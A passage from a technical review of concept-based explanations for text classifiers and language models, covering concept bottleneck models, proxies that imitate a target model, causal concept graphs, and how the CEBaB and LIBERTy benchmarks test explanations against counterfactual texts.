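Tan and colleagues give an example in which one misread concept caused a wrong prediction. A customer praised a bakery but warned of a huge line at lunchtime. The researchers' network recorded the waiting time as unknown and predicted five stars instead of the correct four. Changing the value to negative corrected the prediction.

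Errors in the training labels are harder to undo. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped concept labels in a set of bird photographs before training a network to recognise 200 species from 112 concepts. The network's accuracy at recognising species fell from 74.3% to 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. Concept accuracy still averaged 85.4% with 40% flipped, but it fell to 39.6% for about a quarter of the concepts and stayed near 99% for the others.

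The noisy labels also distorted the weights that a person would read as the explanation. For one species of sparrow, informative concepts such as a grey back lost nearly all their weight, and irrelevant ones gained weight. When Park and colleagues supplied the correct value of every concept, the network recognised only 53.1% of the birds, compared with 99.8% for one trained on clean labels. These networks predict species from images, and real annotators don't make errors at random, so the exact figures won't carry over to text proxies. But a proxy that learns h from badly misread concepts can have the same problem, and correcting the readings afterwards won't repair h.

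### Combining human and machine labels in C3M

C3M is designed to use cheap machine labels without inheriting all their errors. Tan and colleagues add a layer of concepts to a language model, turning it into a concept bottleneck model. They train it to predict the concepts from the text and the output from the concepts, learning both steps together on two sets of reviews. The restaurant data contain 1,755 reviews with human labels for the four original concepts and 2,000 reviews labeled only by ChatGPT. ChatGPT also labels the added concepts in both sets.

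During training, C3M blends pairs of reviews. It draws a weight λ between 0.5 and 1 and computes

z = λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the language model's internal representations of the two reviews. It blends their concept labels and ratings in the same proportion. For example, if λ is 0.8 and only the first review praises the service, the blend counts as 80% praise. Tan and colleagues expect this to make the network less sensitive to individual wrong labels. Their accuracies with RoBERTa were as follows.

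| Training | Restaurant concepts | Restaurant stars | Film concepts | Film sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 96.1% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| ChatGPT's concepts and labels added | 91.5% | 69.9% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| The same, with blending | 96.3% | 72.9% | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| More reviews, no concept layer | – | 73.1% | – | 99.1% |

Adding ChatGPT's labels to the restaurant reviews, which already had many human labels, made both results worse until blending offset the loss. ChatGPT's labels helped a lot with the film reviews, despite their errors, because only 100 training reviews had human labels.

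The 96.4% for film concepts may mostly measure agreement with ChatGPT. The test set in the enlarged film data has 50 reviews with human labels and 1,000 with labels from ChatGPT alone, and Tan and colleagues' description suggests that they used all of them. ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones only 60.5% to 73% of the time.

Like other concept bottleneck models, C3M is a classifier trained on the true ratings, not a proxy for an existing model.

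### Concepts learned from internal states

Researchers can find concepts that nobody thought of by starting from the target model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A learning method takes these states for many texts and returns recurring patterns. The patterns have no names, so someone has to work out what each one means.

Language models now do much of this naming. Feldhus and Kopf describe the usual procedure, in which one model is given texts that strongly activate a pattern and writes a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict how strongly the pattern responds to other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. In 2023, OpenAI researchers did this for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. A high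 score may also partly reflect how well the second model predicts.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) turns named patterns from an image model into an ordinary concept list. It merges names that mean nearly the same thing, then prompts a model to mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. The prompted model receives both the name and the images that activate the pattern most. If the name describes the pattern poorly, the labels may match the name better than the pattern.

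Like a concept in a text, a learned pattern can predict the output without influencing it. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, therefore look for patterns whose removal changes the output. Their method, HI-Concept, splits the target model at an inner layer, scores the internal state against ten learned directions, and uses a small network to rebuild the state from those scores. The rest of the target model then computes the output from the rebuilt state. The impact of concept i is

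|o − o₋ᵢ|

where o is the output with all ten scores and o₋ᵢ is the output with score i set to zero. Training rewards large impacts, along with accurate reconstruction, agreement with the target model's original output and directions that differ from each other.

Zhao and colleagues tested HI-Concept on film reviews and news articles with three target models. For BERT on news, HI-Concept's concepts reproduced 99.9% of the predictions and had an average impact of 0.058. ConceptSHAP, an earlier method that selects concepts for how well they recover the predictions, reproduced 93.5% with an impact of 0.025. HI-Concept had the highest impact in five of the six combinations of data and model, and narrowly missed it in the sixth. Without the reward for impact, its concepts still reproduced 99.9% of BERT's predictions, but their average impact halved to 0.029, so selecting for fidelity alone didn't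 favour the more influential concepts.

The comparison somewhat favours HI-Concept, because it is trained to maximise the same quantity the test measures. Setting a score to zero may also create an internal state that no real text would produce, so the impact may differ from the effect of rewriting a review.

HI-Concept shows the words most associated with each concept but doesn't name the concept. One of its news concepts had the keywords "NBA, football, Yankees, sports", while a ConceptSHAP concept had "one, two, gt, new". Four people picked the words they thought most responsible for the prediction in 100 articles, and HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. The four agreed only moderately, and they saw only the text and the prediction, so the result shows that the concepts are plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

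### Scoring comprehensibility during training

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes readability part of training. Its classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts without labels. It gives every word in a text a weight between 0 and 1 for each concept, adds up each concept's weights, and predicts the class from the totals.

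After this first round of training, GPT-4o sees the ten texts that activate a concept most and either summarises it in at most ten words or reports that it found no common meaning. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the summary to highlight matching words in 100 other texts. The penalty for a concept is

importance × (concept's word weights − highlighting)²

summed over the words and averaged over the texts. A concept that matches its summary gets a small penalty. If GPT-4o finds no meaning, the highlighting is set to zero for every word, which pushes the classifier to stop using the concept. Sun and colleagues repeat the process until the summaries no longer change, which took at most three rounds.

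On CEBaB, ECO-Concept predicted 69.7% of the star ratings correctly, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. Across seven datasets, between 60% and 85% of its concepts had an identifiable meaning. Language models judged this too, so tests with people are better evidence. Given four highlighted texts from CEBaB, participants picked out the one that didn't belong to the concept 76.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the best rival method and 25% for guessing. On beer reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy in predicting the classifier's output from 80.8% to 98.3%, but the best rival reached 96.7%, and the test used only 20 reviews.

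People also largely accepted the language models' judgements, rating their agreement with the summaries between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5. But as with C3M, the classifier learns from the true labels, so if a concept is hard to understand, training can make the classifier use a clearer one. This doesn't work for a proxy of an existing target model, because changing the proxy's concepts doesn't change the target model.

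### Concepts people recognise and concepts the model uses

There is good evidence that recognisable concepts can matter to a target model. In CEBaB, BERT's ratings responded strongly to changes in what a review said about the food, although people had chosen that concept without looking inside BERT. C3M lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on restaurant ratings when it passed everything through ten readable concepts. This result is weaker evidence because it shows only that a network can learn to use such concepts, and an ordinary network may not use them.

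Evidence from models' internal states is less encouraging. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored how well a language model could describe the features. They then amplified individual features while the target model wrote text, and had another language model rate whether the intended concept appeared in fluent, relevant answers.

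The scores for readability and steering had a rank correlation of 0.30, so the more readable of two autoencoders also steered the text better in about 65% of pairs. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the target model's next-word probabilities, the correlation fell to about zero. The study gives little reason to treat a clear description as a sign of influence, though it covers three fairly small models and both scores came from language models.

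These findings are compatible, because CEBaB measures how a change in the text affects the output, while Wang and colleagues change the internal state directly. A target model can respond strongly to praise for the food without having a single internal feature for it. An analyst who wants to know whether gender affects a hiring model's decisions therefore needs gender on the list, even if nothing inside the model corresponds neatly to it, and finding no effect would still be useful. An analyst looking for unexpected influences has more reason to start from learned concepts and then check that changing them changes the output.

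The choice also affects what counts as a reading error. Human labels are the right reference for measuring how the waiter's actual behaviour affects the rating. But when the aim is to describe the model's own intermediate steps, they could make an accurate reading look like a mistake, for example when the target model misses sarcasm.

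## From concepts to the predicted output

The function h turns the concept values that g produces into a predicted output. Researchers fit h to the target model's answers, including its mistakes. Anyone who can query the model can collect these answers without paying people to rate texts.

### The imitation loss

The S-Learner comes from statistics, where researchers use it to estimate how the effect of a treatment varies between people. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to concepts in text. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, its logistic regression gives a probability for each of the five star ratings, and training looks for the regression weights with the lowest imitation loss:

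L = −Σₖ Mₖ(x) · log Pₖ(x)

averaged over the training reviews x. Here Mₖ(x) is the target model's probability for k stars, and Pₖ(x) is the proxy's.

Suppose the target model gives a review a 70% chance of four stars and a 30% chance of three. A proxy with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible for this review. A more confident proxy, with 90% and 10%, has a loss of 0.76. Both losses would be the same even if the diner had given one star, because the formula doesn't use the true rating. Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version of the loss, which evens out both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that unlikely ratings count for more.

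Some commercial models return only a label. The formula still works if M is 1 for that label and 0 for the others, but the proxy learns from less information. For example, if a politer waiter raises the probability of four stars from 51% to 95%, the label is "four stars" both times.

The loss rewards only fidelity. For each combination of concept values, a sufficiently flexible h learns the target model's average output over the reviews with that combination. Because the regression includes all four concepts, its weight for service reflects comparisons between reviews that are similar in food, ambiance and noise. Abraham and colleagues list the S-Learner as one of only two methods in their comparison that control for confounding concepts. However, a simple baseline that uses the rating of a similar review did at least as well in their benchmark. The S-Learner cannot control for a concept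 missing from its list of concepts.

### One review, worked through

A simpler proxy predicts the rating by adding up points, measured in stars, for the concepts. Each value of a concept needs its own points because praise and complaints may not count equally. When crowdworkers removed a complaint about the service, BERT's rating rose by 0.89 stars on average, but when they removed praise for the service, it fell by only 0.45. The points below are invented but roughly follow these measurements.

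| Concept | Negative | Unknown | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −1.0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Service | −0.9 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Ambiance | −0.8 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Noise | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |

Every review starts with 3 stars. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" praises food and ambiance, complains about the service and doesn't mention noise:

3 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 + 0 = 3.4 stars

Switching service to positive gives

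3 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 4.7 stars

so the proxy predicts a rise of 1.3 stars. To check this, an analyst rewrites the review so that the waiter is friendly and runs the target model on both versions. Suppose it gives 3.6 stars to the original and 4.5 to the rewrite. The actual effect is 0.9 stars, so the proxy overestimates it by 0.4, even though it was within 0.2 stars of the target model on each text.

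The two small errors add up because they have opposite signs. If e is the proxy's output minus the target model's, then

error in the effect = e(x′) − e(x)

where x is the original review and x′ the rewrite. A proxy that is always half a star too low has worse fidelity than this one but predicts every effect exactly. Fidelity on original reviews also covers only e(x) and leaves e(x′) unmeasured.

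The additive proxy predicts the same 1.3-star increase for every review in which bad service becomes good. It also gives −0.1 stars to a review that complains about all four aspects. Logistic regression avoids impossible ratings by adding up contributions to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an outcome occurs and the probability that it doesn't. When there are only two outcomes, such as a positive or negative review, a contribution of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 90% only to 98.5%. The same switch can therefore have a smaller effect on a review that is already very favourable, so a reader can no longer tell the size of an effect from the weight alone.

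### Similarity to example sentences

A proxy can also replace the list of labelled concepts with example sentences. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) does this with a proxy called ProtoSurE. It splits a text into sentences and converts each one into a list of numbers with a neural text encoder. It then measures how similar each sentence is to a set of prototypes, which are typical points among the training sentences. A linear classifier turns these similarities into a score for each class, and the proxy adds up the scores over all sentences. To show what a prototype means, ProtoSurE displays the training sentence closest to it.

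In one of the paper's examples, a hotel review praises the room, the staff and the breakfast. The sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype's weight for the positive class is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the positive score. The praise for the staff adds 0.70 and the praise for the breakfast adds 0.45, for a total of 2.02. The negative score is 0.45. Without the sentence about the staff, the positive score would fall to 1.32, and the proxy would probably still predict a positive review.

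Wei and colleagues train ProtoSurE with the imitation loss, using the target model's predicted labels. Two smaller terms penalize prototypes that overlap or that don't resemble any real sentence. The encoder also receives scores for how much each word contributed to the target model's decision. Their method for computing these scores needs access to the target model's internals, but the scores matter little. For Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, they raised fidelity from 97.5% to 98.4%.

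ProtoSurE matched the target model's label 89.6% of the time on average across four open models and four datasets of film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. This match rate, or fidelity, ranged from 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia entries to 98.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE needs few examples. With Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, it reached 96.5% fidelity using 128 texts and 98.4% using 1,024.

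Wei and colleagues also deleted the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked as most important and ran the target model again. For three of the open models, this changed the decision in 16.5% of cases on average, compared with 13.2% for the best of four methods that score individual words. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, a closed model (19.7% against 18.8%). This test does intervene on the text, but it only checks whether ProtoSurE picks out an important sentence, not whether it correctly predicts how much the output changes.

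ProtoSurE is also harder to interpret than the hotel example suggests. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes, and larger numbers generally gave better results, but nobody can take in a thousand example sentences at once. A prototype's meaning is less definite than a label's. The sentence about the spotless room also praises the bed, so its similarity to the prototype doesn't show which of the two matters. And an encoder may place "the staff were rude" close to "the staff were helpful" because both are about staff. ProtoSurE has no service variable that an analyst could switch from negative to positive, so estimating the effect of service requires writing a new sentence.

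### When concepts affect one another

The additive proxy has no arrows between concepts, so it gives only direct effects. A causal graph proxy can include an arrow from noise to ambiance, which lets it also give the total effect of noise.

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, criticise concept bottleneck models for leaving out causal arrows between concepts. A model that sets insurance premiums might treat smoking and other health conditions as separate inputs, even though quitting smoking would change those conditions. Their network learns its graph along with the task, so it is a readable predictor, not a proxy for an existing model.

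Researchers can infer a graph from the outputs of an existing text classifier. Causal discovery algorithms do this by testing which variables still correlate once others are held fixed. For example, if noise and the rating correlate across all reviews but not among reviews with the same ambiance, the algorithm draws no direct arrow from noise to the rating. In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, Robeer, Bex and colleagues applied this approach to a classifier that sorts Reddit comments into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. They used 24 readable features, such as comment length, the number of joyful words and whether the comment mentions a name. Their graphs use a separate type of arrow to connect two variables that share a hidden common cause.

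Before trusting a graph, Robeer and colleagues checked how well the features predicted the classifier's output. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an F1 score of 42% for the four classes. They also tested the graph's stability by relearning it from random 80% samples of the data. Agreement averaged 0.988, where 1 is complete agreement. However, a stable graph may explain very little. For the ambiguous class, stability was 0.98, but the features predicted the output with an F1 score of only 3.5%.

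Fidelity also does little to help choose between graphs, as *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) inadvertently shows. Its proxy takes a causal graph as input and learns the strength of each arrow by imitating the target model's score and predicting the concepts. The paper tests it on bird photographs and records of online purchases, not on language models. With the best graph, fidelity was 94.3% for birds and 96.6% for purchases. With a trivial graph that has no arrows between concepts, it was 93.8% and 96.4%. The two graphs imply different effects of changing a concept, but the proxy imitates the target model almost equally well with either.

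A second version of DiConStruct adjusts the strength of the arrows to each case and reaches about 99% on both datasets. However, it uses the target model's score to compute those strengths, and Moreira and colleagues attribute the improvement to this. Because this version already has the answer it is meant to reproduce, its high score is weak evidence for the concepts.

### Building a graph from chains of rewritten texts

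Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues designed a method specifically for language models, and it uses the target model at nearly every step.

The first step is to replace the dataset's labels with the target model's predictions. In a toy example, someone calls a papaya "bright orange" and "mushy". If the dataset labels the papaya "tasty" but the target model predicts "not tasty", the new label is "not tasty".

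The target model then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, based on small batches of texts with equal numbers from each class. It also assigns each concept a value in every text, which is the set of classes that the concept supports. In a patient's description, a headache might support both migraine and sinusitis. The empty set means that the concept is absent or irrelevant, and the full set means that it is present but doesn't help to distinguish the classes. After every ten batches, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues drop concepts that are rarely informative. To be kept, a concept has to support exactly one class in more than half of the texts when there are two classes, or one or two classes in more than a third of the texts when there are three. They end up with four or five concepts for each task.

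This format creates a shortage of data. Three diseases give eight possible values per concept, so five concepts have 32,768 combinations, but the dataset has only 1,448 patient descriptions. To cover more combinations, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues start a chain of rewrites from each training text. In each of 11 rounds, the program tries to change every concept in turn. For each concept, it picks a class at random and tells the target model to rewrite the text, removing the concept's support for that class if it is present and adding it if it is not.

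For example, a patient writes "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". The concept is sensitivity to light, and the class is migraine. The target model removes the support by writing "I feel a strong headache since this morning". It then assigns concept values to the new text, and the program accepts the rewrite if it meets two conditions:

- sensitivity to light no longer supports migraine
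- no more than one or two other concepts have changed, depending on the setting

If a rewrite fails, the target model receives an explanation and tries again, up to five times. An accepted rewrite joins the data and becomes the starting point for the next change. One original text with five concepts can therefore produce up to 55 new texts.

The structure of the chains comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from complicated probability distributions by making small random changes and accepting only some of them. The resemblance is loose, since the acceptance rule here checks the quality of an edit and doesn't guarantee samples from any particular distribution. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues allow some change in other concepts because concepts may affect one another. But with only four concepts, a tolerance of two means that an edit meant to change one concept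 can also change two of the other three.

Finally, a causal discovery algorithm called σ-CG infers the graph from the concept values and predictions. It can handle variables with several categories and loops in which two concepts affect each other. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues add the rule that the prediction cannot cause anything.

### How well the graphs predict

They applied the method to Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B. The tasks were diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from Toker and colleagues' synthetic patient posts, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and choosing the better of two answers to a Reddit question.

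Nobody knows the correct graph of a model's reasoning, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict. A variable's parents are the concepts whose arrows point directly to it. If the graph is right, the parents should contain all the information that the other concepts have about the variable. They therefore fitted one logistic regression to the prediction's parents and another to each set of concepts that lacked at least one parent. The table shows the share of the target model's predictions that the regression on the parents reproduced, followed by the average for the other sets.

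| Target model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Judging answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67 vs 0.61 | 0.80 vs 0.77 | 0.79 vs 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67 vs 0.59 | 0.84 vs 0.78 | 0.83 vs 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 vs 0.56 | 0.80 vs 0.75 | 0.64 vs 0.62 |
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The parents did better in all nine cases, by 2 to 8 percentage points. They were among the three best sets in 50% to 100% of the tests, compared with about 12% for a random set. Parents also beat the average alternative when the target was another concept.

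The comparison favors the parents because every alternative leaves out at least one of them, and many contain only one or two concepts. If a graph made all five concepts parents of the prediction, every alternative would be a smaller selection from the same five, and the parents would almost certainly beat their average. Such a graph would not show which concepts matter. The absolute figures are also modest, since even the best graphs for diagnosis missed a third of the predictions. These figures are not directly comparable with ProtoSurE's fidelity on original texts, because they come from the rewritten texts, which include unusual combinations of symptoms.

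In another test, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues found that regressions trained with the rewritten texts generally predicted better than those trained on the originals alone. However, they had expanded the test data using the same procedure, which favours training data produced that way.

The graphs for diagnosis used similar concepts for all three models, including fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and sensitivity to light. These match symptoms that Toker and colleagues had built into the data. The concepts for film reviews differed between models, with Gemini's including sincerity and focus, and Qwen's including audience appeal and emotional impact. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason differently. But they extracted concepts only once per model, and they acknowledge that grouping the texts differently could produce other concepts, so some of the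 differences may be due to chance. Some concepts also nearly restate the answer, such as GPT-OSS's "recommendation" and "overall quality". Readers learn little from being told that a model labels a review positive because it rates the overall quality as good.

Judging answers required a separate graph for each question, because the qualities of good nutrition advice have little to do with those of good programming advice. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues built 48 graphs for Gemini, 18 for Qwen and 10 for GPT-OSS. Each graph started with a single example, so the target model first had to write many variations of it without any acceptance checks. Each graph explains the model's preferences on one question and may be useless for others.

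In the judging task, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in more than 30% of cases. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues included both orders in the data so that this wouldn't favour either answer. However, the graphs omit order, which often decides the outcome but isn't a property of either answer.

### From good predictors to causes

In the earlier example with misread food, service helped predict a rating that didn't depend on it. A causal discovery algorithm given those labels could draw an arrow from service to the rating. The test of parents would not detect the false arrow, because food and service together would predict the rating at least as well as either alone. Rewriting texts reduces this risk by creating more reviews with good food and bad service, but it helps less if edits to one concept often change the other.

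A direct test would compare the target model's predictions for pairs of texts from the chains, such as the headache description with and without sensitivity to light, and check whether the graph predicts the same change. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have the texts for this but don't report such a comparison. They note that their evaluation mainly covers direct parents and doesn't verify the graph's longer paths, which a simple list of weights lacks.

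The prompt's wording can also create an apparent effect. In the diagnosis task, the prompt instructs the target model to answer "influenza" if no condition stands out. Removing a symptom might therefore change the diagnosis to influenza because the description has become vague, and the graph would attribute the change to the symptom. The effect is real for the model with that prompt but might disappear with a different one.

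The hardest problem is that the target model proposes the concepts, assigns their values, rewrites the texts and evaluates its own rewrites. If it consistently fails to detect one way of describing sensitivity to light, it can accept a rewrite that still contains the symptom. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues suggest having people or other models check the labels and rewrites, which would catch such mistakes.

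Outside checks would not show whether the concept values came before the prediction. A model might diagnose migraine from the whole text and then, when asked about the headache, report that it supports migraine because that answer fits the diagnosis. The concept values would then predict the output very well, but only because the model had derived them from the diagnosis. Since the method rules out arrows that start at the prediction, the graph would show the headache as a cause of the diagnosis.

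## Testing a proxy against the model's response to changed texts

A direct test of a proxy needs pairs of texts that differ in one concept. An analyst runs the target model on both texts and subtracts the first output from the second to measure the concept's effect. The analyst then switches the same concept in the proxy and compares the predicted effect with the measured one. This can also reveal concept values that only repeat the target model's answer. If the model derived "the headache supports migraine" from its diagnosis, the proxy will predict a large effect for the headache, but removing the headache from the text may change the target model's output little.

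If the output is a single number, such as stars, the error is the difference between the two effects. Most classifiers output a probability for each class, so an effect is a list of changes, one per class. To compare a measured effect m with a predicted effect p, Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

- L2 distance: ‖m − p‖
- cosine distance: 1 − (m · p) / (‖m‖ ‖p‖)
- difference of norms: | ‖m‖ − ‖p‖ |

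Here ‖m‖ is the length of m, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, the difference of norms compares only their sizes, and the L2 distance depends on both.

Suppose a target model sorts restaurant reviews into low, middle and high ratings. An analyst makes two separate changes to one review and sees these effects on the probabilities of the three ratings.

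| Change | Effect on | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service becomes good | Target model | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Service becomes good | Proxy | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Room becomes quiet | Target model | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Room becomes quiet | Proxy | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

For service, m − p is (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2), so the L2 distance is √0.14 = 0.374. The lengths of m and p are 0.566 and 0.245, which differ by 0.321. The cosine distance is 1 − 0.12 / (0.566 × 0.245) = 0.134. For the quiet room, all three distances are zero.

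Two of these distances can be zero even when the proxy is wrong. The difference of norms would be zero if the proxy had predicted exactly the opposite effect for service, (+0.4, 0, −0.4). The cosine distance would be zero if it had predicted half the correct change for every class.

Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness, under which an explanation must rank one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true average effect. Toker and colleagues turned this into a score for individual texts. They subtract the effect of one change from the effect of another, for both the target model and the explanation, and compute the fraction of entries whose signs match. In the example, service minus quiet gives (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3) for the target model and (+0.1, −0.2, +0.1) for the proxy. Two of the three signs match, so the score is 0.67. Multiplying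 all the proxy's predictions by ten would not change the score, so it also works for methods that rate the importance of concepts on an arbitrary scale. Random signs would score about 0.5.

### Human edits in CEBaB

Until 2022, researchers mostly compared explanation methods with one another or tested them on simplified synthetic data. For CEBaB, crowdworkers edited real reviews so that the effects of the changes could be measured. Five workers labelled each text, and the majority label matched the intended value for 99% of the edits. Abraham and colleagues trained the target models on only one version of each review, so the models couldn't learn the effects directly from the edits.

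The study compared six published methods with a simple baseline. To estimate how a polite waiter would change the target model's output for the review with excellent lobster and decor, the baseline picks another real review that praises food, ambiance and service and doesn't mention noise. It then subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on this one. The second review may come from a different restaurant and a very different writer. Even so, for BERT no method beat the baseline on any of the three distances, and only two matched it on any of them. These were the S-Learner, the regression proxy described earlier, and INLP, which removes a concept from the target model's internal state.

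The comparison was slightly uneven because the baseline and the S-Learner used both the new value of the changed concept and predicted labels for all four concepts, while several of the other methods had neither. INLP, one of the methods without this information, still tied with the baseline on cosine distance.

Gat and colleagues later got better results on CEBaB by prompting a language model to rewrite the review. They also proved that methods that imitate counterfactual texts are always order-faithful, meaning that they rank effects in the correct order. For any method that uses only observed data, there is a case with a hidden confounder in which the method ranks two effects wrongly. The proof of order-faithfulness assumes that the target model's average output on the imitations equals its average output under the real intervention. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language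 model's rewrites satisfy this assumption.

### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy in January 2026, partly because they consider CEBaB's edits an imperfect reference. A crowdworker can only guess what the diner would have written if the visit had gone differently. CEBaB's reviews are also short, and its four concepts don't affect one another.

In LIBERTy, a program takes the place of the diner and draws a value for each concept using an equation with random noise. It also draws a persona (a few facts about the author) and a template for the text's structure. GPT-4o then writes the text, with its randomness turned off. To produce the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, uses the same noise to recalculate every concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template.

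One of the datasets consists of job interviews with nurses, in which gender affects the department where a nurse works:

D = round(0.5 · G + 0.4 · R + 0.4 + ε), limited to the range 0 to 3

G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is a code for race, and ε is noise. The departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3). For a man with R = 0 and ε = 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry. If he were a woman, the sum would be 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. Toker and colleagues print a pair of interviews in which this happens. The measured effect of gender therefore includes the effect of the new department, and a proxy without an arrow from gender to department would leave out that part.

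| Dataset | Texts | What the target model predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | One of three levels of quality | 998 |

Toker and colleagues explained five target models. They trained three fairly small ones (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the generated texts, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without training them. They tested eight explanation methods. Five of these are matching methods, which search 500 other texts for similar ones with the desired concept value. The table gives the mean of the three distances (lower is better) and the order-faithfulness (higher is better), averaged over models and datasets.

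| Method | How it approximates the changed text | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Similar texts according to a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Texts with similar probabilities for the other concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Texts with the same predicted values for the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence matching | Similar texts according to a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
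| Pretrained matching | Similar texts according to a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Gemini-1.5-Pro rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | Removes the concept from the internal state | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptShap, ranks concepts only over a whole dataset, so it doesn't score individual texts. None of the eight methods is a proxy of the form h(g(x)), but the same test could be used on one.

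Much of fine-tuned matching's lead may come from its resemblance to some of the target models, because it measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same labels. When the target model was also a DeBERTa network, fine-tuned matching had an error of only 0.16, compared with 0.34 for ConVecs. For GPT-4o, the kind of model that most needs an outside explanation, the errors were 0.48 and 0.52, so fine-tuned matching was only slightly better than ConVecs, which matches on readable concepts.

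Order-faithfulness is also hard to interpret when the target model's output barely changes. Changing a nurse's gender shifted Qwen-2.5's three probabilities by a total of 1.31 on average, but Llama's by only 0.23. On these interviews, all five matching methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56 for Llama, close to chance. When two effects are both tiny, incidental wording can determine which is larger, but ordering them wrongly lowers the score as much as it would for large effects.

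Toker and colleagues say the prompted models reacted weakly to demographic concepts because of training meant to reduce bias. But these models never saw the generated data, so they could not have learned its built-in effects. GPT-4o was also more sensitive to race in the interviews than the other four models were.

### Why generated counterfactuals fell behind

Rewriting with a language model did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. To explain this, Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models edit in much the same way, changing as few words as possible. CEBaB's reference texts are human edits, so a language model can closely imitate them. LIBERTy's reference texts come from its equations, which Gemini was not given. Gemini's prompt included the fact that a nurse's department might change along with her gender, but not which department she would then work in.

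But mistakes about the other concepts can't fully explain this. In the disease data, only two symptoms affect another symptom, yet generated counterfactuals scored worst there (0.67 and 0.36). Approx did much better, even though it ignores such effects entirely because it searches for texts in which all other concepts stay the same.

The way GPT-4o writes probably matters too. For one pair of personal statements, the program changed only the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium. The new version also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, which the original does not. A hiring model might respond to these achievements rather than to the status. LIBERTy counts GPT-4o as part of the process that produces the texts, so the achievements are by definition part of the effect of status. Matched texts can include such additions because GPT-4o wrote those texts too,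 whereas a minimal edit by Gemini leaves the additions out.

Two choices in the setup also put rewriting at a disadvantage. Toker and colleagues describe averaging over three texts only for the matching methods, although Gat and colleagues found that averaging improved every method they tested, including rewriting. Toker and colleagues also chose a rewriting prompt that names the concepts that can and can't change. They call it the best of four, but another prompt had slightly lower error and higher order-faithfulness in their results. That difference is far too small to change the ranking.

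An order-faithfulness of 0.49 suggests that Gemini's rewrites don't satisfy the assumption in Gat and colleagues' proof. For Llama on the disease data, the score was 0.10, far below chance. Ties could explain this, because if two rewrites both leave the target model's output unchanged, the predicted difference is zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign.

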